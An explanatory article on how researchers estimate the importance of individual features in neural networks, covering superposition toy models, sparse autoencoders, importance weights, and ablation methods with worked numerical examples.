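# Measuring how much individual features matter in trained neural networks

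## Features, losses and the question of what matters

A feature is a property that a neural network represents, and its importance is a number for how much it contributes to the network's performance. A language model may represent many thousands of features, such as that a passage is in French or that the subject of a sentence is plural. Some presumably improve its predictions a great deal and others hardly at all. Researchers choose each feature's importance when they build simplified theoretical models of neural networks, but they have to estimate it for trained language models. They have proposed several estimates, which measure different things.

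### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use for experiments, the main list has 768 numbers. This list is a vector, an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions, which we call h.

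The usual working assumption is that h is a sum of features. Each feature i has a fixed direction d_i, which is a vector of length 1, and a strength a_i that varies from token to token and is zero when the property is absent. In two dimensions, for example, suppose one feature has direction d_1 = (1, 0) and another has direction d_2 = (0.6, 0.8). If their strengths on some token are 2 and 5, then h = 2(1, 0) + 5(0.6, 0.8) = (2, 0) + (3, 4) = (5, 4).

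The simplest way to read a feature's strength back out of h is to project h onto the feature's direction. For the feature along d_1 this gives 5, although its true strength is 2. The extra 3 comes from the other feature, which has strength 5 and a direction that overlaps with d_1 by 0.6 (0.6 × 5 = 3). This kind of error is called interference, and it vanishes when the directions are perpendicular.

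The evidence that features are directions is decent but incomplete. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites word-vector arithmetic, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", and the many individual neurons that each respond to one recognizable thing. However, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes representations of weekdays and months that form circles in a two-dimensional plane, which a single direction with a strength cannot capture. Researchers still dispute whether such circles are themselves features or a by-product of many correlated one-dimensional features.

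### Cross-entropy loss and KL divergence

At every position in a text, a language model gives a probability to each token that could come next. The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. For example, if a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "sofa" 0.4 and "roof" 0.1 after "the cat sat on the", and the text continues with "mat", the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. If the model had given "mat" only 0.25, the loss would have been 1.39 nats, because halving the probability of the correct token always adds 0.69 nats.

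A model's overall loss is its average loss per token over a large body of text. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports a loss of 3.139 nats for GPT-2 small on its evaluation text. This means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 4.3% (the geometric mean), which is reasonable given that it chooses among some fifty thousand tokens.

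Now suppose that someone alters the activations inside the model, for example by deleting a feature, and the predictions change. One way to size up the alteration is the change in loss. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full set of predictions before and after. If p(x) is the original probability of token x and q(x) the new one, then

KL = Σ_x p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ).

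KL is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and positive otherwise. The change in loss behaves differently, as two invented alterations of the cat example show:

| | "mat" | "sofa" | "roof" | Loss when "mat" follows | Change in loss | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.69 | | |
| Alteration A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Alteration B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.51 | −0.18 | 0.02 |

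Alteration A redistributes probability among the wrong answers. The loss at this position does not change, because it depends only on the probability of "mat", but KL is sizable. Alteration B improves the prediction, so the loss falls, but KL is still positive because it measures any difference from the original prediction.

KL equals the average rise in loss if the next token followed the original model's own probabilities. Over a text in which "mat", "sofa" and "roof" followed 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, Alteration A would raise the average loss by 0.42 nats, the same as its KL. So the two measures agree on average for a perfectly calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the true frequencies in every context. They differ where the model's probabilities are wrong, as every real model's are in some contexts. A feature that pushes the predictions hard in an unhelpful direction can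 have a large KL and still make the model perform worse.

### Two features in one dimension

A space of 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model can plausibly use far more features than that. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. Researchers call this superposition, and Elhage and colleagues showed that it occurs in small networks trained on artificial data.

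Why would the interference ever be worth it? The smallest possible case, which Shi and colleagues work through, has two features and a single dimension, so that h is just one number. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), independently of the other. One feature points in the positive direction and the other in the negative direction, which makes h = a_1 − a_2. The readout takes the positive part of h as the strength of feature 1 and the positive part of −h as the strength of feature 2. (This "keep the positive part" operation is the ReLU, a standard component of neural networks.)

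The readout is right when only feature 1 is on (h = 1), when only feature 2 is on (h = −1), and when both are off (h = 0). It fails only when both are on, because h is then 1 − 1 = 0 and the readout shows both as absent.

The average error this causes depends on how often it happens. Suppose each feature has a firing rate of 5%, meaning that it is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other. Both are active on 0.25% of inputs, and each such input produces two errors, so the average squared error is 0.005. Reserving the dimension for feature 1 and ignoring feature 2 would produce an error on the 5% of inputs where feature 2 is active, for an average squared error of 0.05, ten times as large. With equal firing rates, sharing the dimension gives a lower error than reserving it if the rate is below one half.

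The ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A linear probe (a linear predictor fitted to the activations) can therefore score poorly on a feature that the network stores well.

So far, errors on the two features have counted equally. Suppose instead that an error on feature 1 adds a hundred times as much to the loss as the same error on feature 2. The loss from sharing is now 0.0025 × (100 + 1), or about 0.25, while the loss from ignoring feature 2 is still 0.05. The better solution is now to give feature 1 the dimension to itself and leave feature 2 unrepresented, even though the firing rates have not changed. The factor of one hundred is the importance of feature 1 relative to feature 2, and one cannot predict what a network of this kind will store without knowing it.

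### Splitting an activation into features

The directions are known from the start in the toy case, but not in a trained language model. Because of superposition, researchers cannot find them by examining neurons one at a time. The most common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one without changing the larger network.

An SAE's encoder multiplies h by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which yields a long list of strengths a_i. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction d_i and adds up the results to approximate h. Training rewards a close match to h and penalizes large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. This relies on the assumption that the network's own features are rarely active, so that a description with few active directions has a good chance of finding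 them. The penalty also makes strengths systematically too small, a side effect that *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes as shrinkage. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways, partly for this reason.

The approximation is never exact. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore write the activation as the sum of the SAE's features plus whatever the SAE missed:

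h = Σ_i a_i d_i + ε

The vector ε is the error term, and including it makes the equation exact by construction. This makes it possible to change the strength of one feature without changing anything else in h. (SAEs also learn an offset that is the same for every token. The formula omits it because it cancels when one compares two activations from the same layer.)

One of the SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small started with 46,080 directions for a space of 768 dimensions, and on average about 69 of them were active on a token. When the researchers replaced the activations with the SAE's approximation, in effect dropping ε, the model's loss rose by 0.145 nats, and the typical probability of the right token fell from about 4.3% to about 3.7%.

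Many papers instead report this damage as the percentage of the loss that the SAE "recovers", where 100% is the original model and 0% is the model with the activations set to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) rightly objects that zeroing the activations can damage a model so badly that even a poor approximation scores well by comparison. This makes the percentage easier to misread than a difference in nats. For example, if zeroing the activations raises the loss from 3 to 12 nats, an SAE that raises it from 3 to 4 has recovered 89%, even though an increase of a full nat is very large.

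In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the error term ε accounted for 1–15% of the variance of the activations. When they removed the error terms from the model's main activation vectors, performance on their grammar tasks suffered severely, so ε can affect the model's behavior more than its share of the variance suggests. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divided the error in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model into a part that a linear formula can predict from the activation and a remainder. Both parts contributed to the rise in loss, roughly in proportion to their size, which suggests that neither is harmless noise. Any ranking of features by importance therefore leaves out an unlabeled quantity that may matter more than most of the features it ranks.

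A second reservation is that the features the SAE does find are estimates, and sometimes poor ones. Shi and colleagues cite a test on a model trained on chess, where the properties of the board are known. SAE features reached a coverage score of 0.48 for those properties, while probes fitted with the right answers reached 0.98 on the same activations. A larger SAE may also split one feature into several narrower ones, each with its own firing rate and importance. Finally, ordinary SAE training optimizes for a close match to h, so it tends to find directions that make up a lot of h. Braun and colleagues point out that these need not be the directions that contribute most to the model's performance.

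### Why importance needs measuring

The two-feature example is a simple case of a broader theory. Toy models of superposition predict which features a network will store, and which of those will have their own dimension and which will share dimensions. The predictions for each feature depend on its firing rate and its importance, so testing the theory on a real network requires measuring both.

Firing rates are easy to measure. Given an SAE, one runs the model on a lot of text and counts the tokens on which each feature's activation a_i is above zero. The SAE's faults affect the count, but it is clear what is being counted.

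There is no such obvious procedure for measuring importance, and without one the theory is close to untestable. If a network fails to store a feature it could have used, a defender of the theory can always reply that the feature must have been unimportant. That reply is convincing only if there is a way to measure the feature's importance that does not depend on whether the network stored it. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues left open whether one can estimate the importances and firing rates of features in real models. They tentatively suggested training models of several sizes and inferring the answer from how the loss changes. They raised a related question, whether superposition would disappear in a large enough network, which also depends on how importance and firing rate vary across features. Shi and colleagues still list that question as open four years later.

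Measuring how much a feature matters is difficult partly because "matters" can mean several things. It can mean how heavily the training objective weights errors on the feature, how much deleting the feature from the trained network raises the loss, or how steeply the loss responds to a slight change in the feature's strength. It can also mean how much the output changes, for better or worse, or how much worse the best possible network would do if it could not represent the feature.

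## The importance weight in toy models of superposition

In the toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced, a feature's importance is a number that the researcher chooses before training. The loss multiplies the feature's squared error by this number. It is much less clear what the number should correspond to in a real network, and researchers have since used "importance" for other parameters.

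### The model and its loss

The input to the toy model is a list of n numbers, x_1 to x_n, which the researcher generates at random. Each number is the strength of one feature. It is zero with probability S, the feature's sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The firing rate is therefore p = 1 − S. The network compresses the list into a hidden layer of m dimensions, fewer than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

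h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix of learned weights. The network stores feature i along the column W_i and recovers it by projecting h onto the same column. These columns have no fixed length, unlike the directions d_i of an SAE. A column's length is close to 1 if the network stores the feature and close to 0 if it does not. The bias b_i is a learned constant. For a feature that the network does not store, it supplies the feature's average value, which is the best available guess. For a stored feature, a slightly negative bias pushes small amounts of interference below zero, where the ReLU removes them.

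The loss adds up the weighted squared errors over all features and inputs:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The importance weight I_i multiplies the squared error on feature i in the loss. Suppose two features have true strengths of 0.8 and 0, the network outputs 0.6 and 0.1, and the importances are 1 and 5. The first feature adds 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 to the loss and the second adds 5 × 0.1² = 0.05, so the smaller error adds more to the loss. Multiplying every importance by the same constant only rescales the loss, so only the ratios between importances matter.

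In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five hidden dimensions on 20 features whose importance fell by 30% per feature. When every feature was always on, the network stored only the five most important, in perpendicular directions. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them by letting directions overlap, starting with the less important ones. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a similar run with eight dimensions and 32 features that were each active 5% of the time, with importance falling by 10% per feature. The network stored 22 features and dropped the ten least important, whose weights ranged from about 4% to 10% of the largest.

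### What the weight stands for

Elhage and colleagues included the importance weight because some features can reduce the loss on a task more than others. In their example, a floppy-ear detector might be among the most valuable features for an image classifier that has to distinguish many breeds of dog. They often imagined infinitely many features with importance falling toward zero, so that any network would have to leave some out.

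This explanation is looser than the definition, because how much a feature can reduce the toy loss depends on its firing rate as well as its weight. A feature with a large I_i that fires once in a million inputs can reduce the total loss very little. Most of the paper's experiments used the same firing rate for every feature, so in those experiments features with larger weights could also reduce the loss more, and the difference didn't matter.

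The importance weight has no direct counterpart in a language model. The toy network is trained to reproduce its features, so each feature has its own error, which the weight multiplies. A language model's loss depends only on the probability of the next token, so it has no term for whether the model correctly represented that a passage is in French. Elhage and colleagues address this difference in a single remark, that the real-network analogue of a feature's benefit is its potential to improve predictions "if represented accurately".

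That remark describes what a feature could do for a network, whether or not the network stores it. In the run with 32 features, the ten dropped features all had positive importance, but deleting them from the trained network would have changed almost nothing because their columns in W were already close to zero. So importance in the toy models is not the same as the effect of deleting a feature from a trained network.

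### Feature benefit and interference

Why does the network drop some features and not others? Elhage and colleagues answered this by splitting the loss into two parts. Suppose that feature i is the only one on, with strength 1. Then h = W_i. The readout of feature i is ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i), where ‖W_i‖ is the length of the column, and it should be 1. The readout of any other feature j is ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j), and it should be 0. Adding up the weighted squared errors for each choice of i gives

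Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)²

"Toy Models of Superposition" calls the first sum feature benefit. It measures the loss that remains because the network represents features badly. If the bias is zero, the term for feature i falls from I_i when the network ignores the feature to zero when it stores the feature perfectly. The second sum is interference, which comes from overlapping columns.

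With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no error when only one feature is on, as in the earlier example of two features in one dimension. The trained networks therefore often place two features in exactly opposite directions. Without the ReLU, an overlap of −0.3 would add as much error as an overlap of 0.3, and storing more features than there are dimensions would never lower the loss.

The formula treats all features as equally frequent. If their firing rates differ, each term needs a factor for how often it applies, which for rare features is roughly the firing rate p_i. The benefit term for feature i then has weight p_i I_i, and the term for interference from i in the readout of j has weight p_i I_j. Interference therefore scales with the firing rate of the feature that causes it and the importance of the feature whose readout it affects.

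Suppose feature A fires 10% of the time and has an importance of 1, while feature B fires 1% of the time and has an importance of 10. The product p_i I_i is 0.1 for both, so storing either one on its own reduces the loss by the same amount. Suppose also that their directions overlap by 0.3 and no bias filters out the interference. When A fires alone at strength 1, it produces an error of 0.3 in the readout of B, which adds 0.1 × 10 × 0.3² = 0.09 to the average loss. When B fires alone at strength 1, the error in the readout of A adds only 0.01 × 1 × 0.3² = 0.0009. The interference from A to B therefore adds a hundred times as much loss as the interference from B to A, even though p_i I_i is the same for both features.

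Networks with separate input and output weights can make interference between two features stronger in one direction than the other. In a second toy model, which computes absolute values, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that served two features, with input weights of size 2 and ½ and output weights of size ½ and 2. Ignoring signs, each feature comes out at its correct strength, since 2 × ½ = 1. But the first feature leaks into the second output at four times its strength (2 × 2), while the second leaks into the first output at only a quarter of its strength (½ × ½). Another neuron suppressed the second output in the cases where the leak would have done the most damage.

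### Ignored, shared or stored alone

Depending on the balance between benefit and interference, a network can ignore a feature, store it in a dimension shared with other features, or give it a dimension of its own. To see when each happens, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one hidden dimension. They fixed the importance of feature 1 at 1, varied that of feature 2 from 0.1 to 10, and varied the firing rate of both features together from 100% down to 1%. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the results of the other nine.

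They compared the results, which they plotted as a phase diagram, with three simple solutions. For strengths between 0 and 1, the average losses work out as follows:

| Solution | Weights | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore feature 2 | W = [1, 0] | I_2 (p/3 − p²/4) |
| Ignore feature 1 | W = [0, 1] | I_1 (p/3 − p²/4) |
| Share the dimension | W = [1, −1] | (I_1 + I_2) p²/6 |

The expression p/3 − p²/4 is the variance of a feature's strength, which is the average squared error if the network always outputs the feature's average strength. Both features are on in a fraction p² of inputs. On those inputs, sharing makes each readout wrong by the smaller of the two strengths, so each readout's average squared error is 1/6.

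With equal importances, sharing has the lowest loss of the three for firing rates below 57%. If feature 2 has an importance of 0.1, that threshold drops to 16%, and above it ignoring feature 2 has the lowest loss. If feature 2 has an importance of 10, the threshold is again 16%, but above it the loss is lowest when feature 2 gets the dimension and feature 1 is ignored. The trained networks broadly followed this pattern.

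The calculation also shows that when the two features fire at different rates and feature 2 is rare, its importance affects whether it should share a dimension with feature 1, but its firing rate does not. The loss from sharing becomes (I_1 + I_2) p_1 p_2/6, and the loss from ignoring feature 2 is about I_2 p_2/3. Both are proportional to p_2, so it cancels when the two are compared. Adding feature 2 to a dimension that already holds feature 1 therefore lowers the loss if p_1 is below 2I_2/(I_1 + I_2).

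This stops being true when more features compete for the space. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five equally important features in two dimensions, each firing 5% of the time, and the five directions formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the others moved away from it. When they made it about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

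The boundaries in the two-feature diagram are not all sharp, although Elhage and colleagues compare them to the transitions between ice and water. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features and one dimension exactly, leaving out the biases. As the firing rate changes, the best weights shift smoothly from representing only one feature to representing both in the same dimension. McGrath also found a fourth outcome for features that are both frequent and important, in which the network stores them in the *same* direction, with weights of about 0.71 each, so its output does not distinguish them. The transition to this outcome does appear to be abrupt.

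### The choice of unit

An importance weight also depends on the unit used to measure the feature's strength. This is easiest to see in a network with separate weights for writing features into h and for reading them out.

Suppose we record the strength of feature i on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, so that every x_i becomes ten times as large. Dividing the feature's input weights by 10 leaves h unchanged. Multiplying its output weights and its bias by 10 makes the readout ten times as large, as the new scale requires, because ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z). The error on feature i is then ten times as large and its square a hundred times as large, so dividing I_i by 100 keeps the loss the same on every input. The same holds for any positive c, so multiplying x_i by c and dividing I_i by c² does not change the problem the network has to solve.

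An importance of 4 on the old scale and 0.04 on the new one therefore describe the same feature in the same situation. Neither number has a meaning until a strength of 1 is defined. The product of I_i and the mean square of x_i stays the same when the unit changes, because I_i is divided by c² and the mean square is multiplied by c².

This product is the average loss from feature i if the network always outputs zero for it. In the original toy model the mean square is p_i/3, so the product is p_i I_i/3. (If the bias supplies the feature's average instead of zero, the variance replaces the mean square, and for a firing rate of 5% the loss is about 4% lower.) The firing rate does not depend on the unit either, so one can divide by it to get I_i/3, the average loss per input on which the feature is active. Comparing importance across features requires choosing between these two measures, because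 a rare feature can rank near the top by loss per active input and near the bottom by loss over all inputs.

The original model does not allow this rescaling because it uses the same matrix for writing and reading, so one cannot divide W_i by 10 in one role and multiply it by 10 in the other. The range from 0 to 1 is therefore a real assumption of that model, and its importances are comparable only because all features have the same range. Features in a language model have no such given range. An SAE's convention that every direction has length 1 fixes a unit for each feature's strength, but that unit reflects the size of activations, not which errors matter to the model's predictions.

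### Importance as a coefficient in the target

Another well-known toy model uses the word importance for a different parameter. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a network that has to compute a single number from its features, instead of reproducing each one. Several of the researchers worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The correct answer y and the network's answer ỹ are

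y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

ỹ = Σ_r (w_r·x)² + b

Each of the D neurons takes a weighted sum of the features, using its own row of weights w_r, and squares it. The network adds up these squares to get its output ỹ. The researchers call v_i the importance of feature i. It is the coefficient that sets how much the feature contributes to the correct answer y. The loss is (ỹ − y)², so there is no separate error for each feature that could be weighted.

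With fewer neurons than features, some neurons have to handle several features at once. Squaring a sum such as x_1 + x_2 produces the unwanted product 2x_1x_2, which does not occur in the correct answer. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss is

(k − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)²

As before, W_i is the column of weights for feature i. The first sum is the error from giving features the wrong coefficients, and the second is the interference from the unwanted products. The number k is the average of x_i⁴, which is large for rare features. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and its nonzero values are spread evenly over a range around zero, then k = 1.8/p. A firing rate of 5% gives k = 36, and a firing rate of 60% gives k = 3. The larger k is, the less the interference matters relative to the first sum.

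#### Dividing up the dimensions

To work out which features share, Scherlis and colleagues used a quantity they call capacity, the fraction of a dimension that the network gives to feature i:

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

The sum in the denominator includes feature i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1, and an ignored feature has a capacity of 0. Two features of equal length in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = ½ each. For three unit-length features spaced evenly around a circle, each overlap is −½ and each capacity is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, so together they use up the two dimensions exactly. Elhage and colleagues had defined the same quantity under the name dimensionality. (The word capacity has other uses as well; Shi and colleagues list seven.)

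The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, and networks seem to reach this limit in practice. In 3,200 training runs of the Elhage model with equal importances, *Spectral Superposition* (2026) found that the capacities added up to approximately the number of hidden dimensions.

A feature's marginal value is the reduction in loss per unit of extra capacity. If one feature has a higher marginal value than another, moving capacity to it from the other lowers the loss. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions must therefore have the same marginal value. A feature with a capacity of 1 can have a higher marginal value because its capacity cannot increase, and an ignored feature can have a lower one because its capacity is already 0.

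In the quadratic model the result is explicit. There is a threshold t, which depends on the number of dimensions and on all the importances, and for k above 3 a feature with importance v_i gets

C_i = ((k − 1)v_i/t − 2) / (k − 3)

with anything below 0 rounded up to 0 and anything above 1 rounded down to 1. Features with v_i above t get their own dimension and those below 2t/(k − 1) get nothing. For a firing rate of 5%, features with importances between about 6% and 100% of the threshold share dimensions, and one at half the threshold gets a capacity of 0.47. For k of 3 or less there is no sharing, because the value of extra capacity does not diminish as a feature gets more of it. The network then does at least as well by storing the D most important features and ignoring the rest.

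Marginal value cannot rank the importance of features that share dimensions, because their marginal values are equal at the optimum. Even if one feature is ten times as important as another, the network gives it enough extra capacity to equalize their marginal values. This argument requires only that extra capacity never increases the loss and that the network can divide the capacity budget in any way, so it does not depend on the details of the quadratic model or even on this exact definition of capacity.

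The exact thresholds are much less general. When Scherlis and colleagues trained the Elhage model with six features in three dimensions, some features shared dimensions even though they were orders of magnitude more important than any other. In their own model, a feature that much more important than the others always gets its own dimension.

#### The cost of removing a feature

If a feature has a dimension to itself in the quadratic model, its column satisfies ‖W_i‖² = v_i and is perpendicular to the others, so it contributes nothing to either sum in the loss. Removing the feature by setting its column to zero leaves the interference unchanged and raises the first sum, and therefore the loss, by (k − 1)v_i².

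The formula assumes that the bias b adjusts to the removal. Without the feature, the network's output is too low by v_i x_i², which averages v_i because x_i has variance 1, and a new bias can correct for that average. If everything else, including the bias, stays as trained, removing the feature raises the loss by kv_i² instead. The difference is small at a firing rate of 5% (35v_i² against 36v_i²), but at 60% the increase in loss is 50% larger if the bias stays fixed.

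Doubling I_i in the Elhage model doubles the loss from leaving a feature out, while doubling v_i in the quadratic model quadruples it. Squaring v_i makes it act like I_i only in the first sum of the loss, where (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² equals v_i² times the squared fractional error in the coefficient. Interference still differs between the models. In the Elhage model, an error in the readout of an important feature adds more to the loss than the same error elsewhere, whereas in the quadratic model all interference ends up in one shared output and its contribution to the loss depends only on how much the columns overlap.

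The later paper *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) defines importance more broadly still. In its model, a feature's importance is the value of making it cleanly readable, which covers how frequent, predictive and relevant to the task the feature is. This may be closer to what people usually mean by the word, but it includes the firing rate in the importance, and the example of features A and B shows that the two need to be kept separate.

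### Toy models with equal importances

Much of the recent theory avoids the problem by setting all importances equal. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes the mainstream approach as minimizing a plain squared error, with a firing rate for each feature and no importance weights. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) also give every feature the same importance in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, where they trained networks on 10,000 features, with an average of 10 or 50 active at a time.

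Some of Guo and colleagues' networks had too few dimensions to store every feature. When all the features also had the same firing rate, these networks stored some and dropped the rest. Nothing in the data distinguished the stored features from the dropped ones, so a feature's absence from a network doesn't prove that it was less important or less frequent than the features the network kept. When Guo and colleagues varied the firing rates, the more frequent features were more likely to be stored, and they received more of the hidden space and less interference.

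A smaller experiment, in Jain's *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models* (2024), also combined equal importances with varying firing rates but found the opposite result: the networks dropped the *most* frequent features. Jain had no clear explanation, but a commenter suggested that the networks rely on the bias for features that are almost always on. The variance formula supports this. Ignoring a feature that is on for every input adds 1/12 to the loss, the same as ignoring one that is on a third of the time, because a constant guess is already fairly accurate for a feature that never switches off. Such a feature would also interfere with the others on every input. Guo and colleagues' features were active on 0.1% to 0.5% of inputs on average, where the loss from ignoring a feature is almost proportional to its firing rate. If Jain's most frequent features were active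 on most inputs, the two results are compatible.

Setting every importance to 1 is harmless in a network with separate weights for writing and reading, as long as typical strengths can differ between features, because one can then choose units that make all the importances equal. But Guo and colleagues use one matrix for both purposes and draw all strengths from the same range, so their model cannot include a feature that is rare but adds a lot to the loss when the network gets it wrong, such as feature B above.

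## Removing a feature and measuring the loss

The most direct way to estimate how much a feature matters in a trained network is to remove it and measure how much worse the predictions become. Researchers call this ablation. The ablation effect of feature i is

Δ_i = average over tokens of [ L(h − a_i d_i) − L(h) ]

where L(h) is the loss with the activation h that the network computed, and L(h − a_i d_i) is the loss after someone subtracts the feature's contribution. The weights stay as trained. (Retraining the network after the removal would measure something else, because the network could learn to do without the feature.)

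### Computing the effect

One chooses a layer, an SAE for that layer and a body of text, and then

1. runs the unaltered model on the text and records the loss at each position;
2. runs the model again up to the chosen layer and uses the SAE's encoder to find a_i at each position;
3. subtracts a_i d_i from h at each position and lets the later layers continue from the result;
4. records the new losses, subtracts the old ones and averages the differences.

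Step 3 removes only the feature's own contribution. In the earlier example with h = 2(1, 0) + 5(0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4), removing feature 1 leaves (3, 4). Erasing h's entire component along d_1 would leave (0, 4) and also delete part of feature 2's contribution.

The subtraction leaves the SAE's error term ε in h. Dropping ε as well would add the same amount to every feature's effect (0.145 nats for the GPT-2 SAE of Braun and colleagues). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cancel the added amount by using the SAE's approximation in both runs, but they then measure each feature's effect in a slightly damaged model instead of the original.

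Removing a feature can lower the loss. In an example from Guo, Li and Chen's *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing one feature raised this to 0.403, which lowers the loss by 0.14 nats if "Turkish" is the next token. Removing another feature hardly changed the probability, although it altered h by four times as much. So the size of a feature's contribution to h is a poor guide to its effect on the prediction.

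The procedure takes a lot of compute because every feature needs its own run over the text. An SAE with 46,080 features needs 46,080 runs, which is the main reason researchers often use gradient estimates instead.

### Per token and per occurrence

The per-token effect averages over all tokens, and the per-occurrence effect averages over only the tokens where the feature is active. Like the loss over all inputs and the loss per active input in the toy model, they can rank features in opposite orders. Suppose a feature for a rare disease is active on 1 token in 10,000 and lowers the loss by 0.5 nats each time, while a feature for formal writing is active on 1 token in 10 and lowers the loss by 0.001 nats each time. The disease feature matters 500 times as much per occurrence, but the formal writing feature matters twice as much per token, because it lowers the average loss by 0.0001 nats and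 the disease feature lowers it by 0.00005.

The per-token effect is the change in the quantity that training minimizes, so it is the natural measure of how much the network gains from a feature overall. The per-occurrence effect is more useful for predicting how the model would handle the rare disease without the feature.

If a feature affects only the prediction at its own position, its per-token effect is its firing rate times its per-occurrence effect. But in a transformer, a feature can also affect predictions at later positions. A feature that marks a subject as plural may be most useful several words later, when the model predicts "is" or "are". Suppose such a feature is active on 1 token in 1,000, and each time it lowers the loss by 0.1 nats on the next token and by 0.3 nats on a later one, where it is no longer active. Averaging over active tokens gives 0.1 nats, which leaves out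 the later 0.3. Dividing the per-token effect by the firing rate gives 0.0004/0.001 = 0.4 nats, which includes both.

### What to put in the feature's place

Subtracting a_i d_i sets the feature's strength to zero. Researchers also replace the strength with other values, which measures different things. The table compares these replacements for two invented features, assuming that the loss rises by 0.01 times the squared difference between the true strength and the replacement. The rare feature has a strength of 10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. The always-active feature has a strength of 10 on half of the tokens and 12 on the other half.

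| Replacement | What the rise in loss measures | Rare feature | Constant companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Cost of losing the contribution altogether | 0.010 | 1.220 |
| The feature's mean | Cost of losing its variation around the mean | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Its value on a random other input | Cost of a value unrelated to the input | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| The constant that gives the lowest loss | Lowest possible cost of losing all information about the input | 0.010 | 0.010 |

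Setting the constant companion to zero gives a measured effect more than a hundred times as large as setting it to its mean. The feature carries little information, but the later layers depend on its constant contribution, much as they depend on a bias. Zero is a natural choice for rare features because it is their usual value, and their mean is close to it. In both cases, random values give twice the effect that the mean does. For the rare feature, this is because random values turn it on where it should be off about as often as they turn it off where it should be on.

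The best constant equals the mean in this example only because the loss is quadratic. In a real network, it has to be searched for. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use gradient descent to find it and call the method optimal ablation. They argue that other replacements mix two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried. Spoofing is the addition of false information, as when a random value makes the later layers respond as if to a different input, or to one unlike any in training. No replacement that ignores the input can do better than the best constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average loss over a mixture can't be lower than the loss of its best member.

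Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop, Mary hands something over, and the model has to name John as the recipient. They ablated attention heads, which carry information between positions, and MLP blocks, which are layers of ordinary neurons. They then compared the ablated model's predictions with the original model's, rather than with the true next token. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11% of the effect under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under random replacement. Most of what the usual methods measured was therefore spoofing. Heads and MLP blocks are active on every input, however, and the gap is probably much smaller for rare SAE features, because replacing one with a constant far from zero would do damage on all the tokens where the feature is normally off.

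### Direct effects, total effects and self-repair

The ablation effect is a total effect, because it includes the resulting changes in later layers. The direct effect includes only what a component contributes straight to the output. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the running vector h, and the model computes its logits (the scores it turns into probabilities) from the final sum. Researchers measure a direct effect by removing a component while holding the outputs of all other components at their original values.

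In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model recalls facts. For most layers and prompts, they found that the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though the removal also deprives later layers of an input. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the model's original answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. For removals in the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

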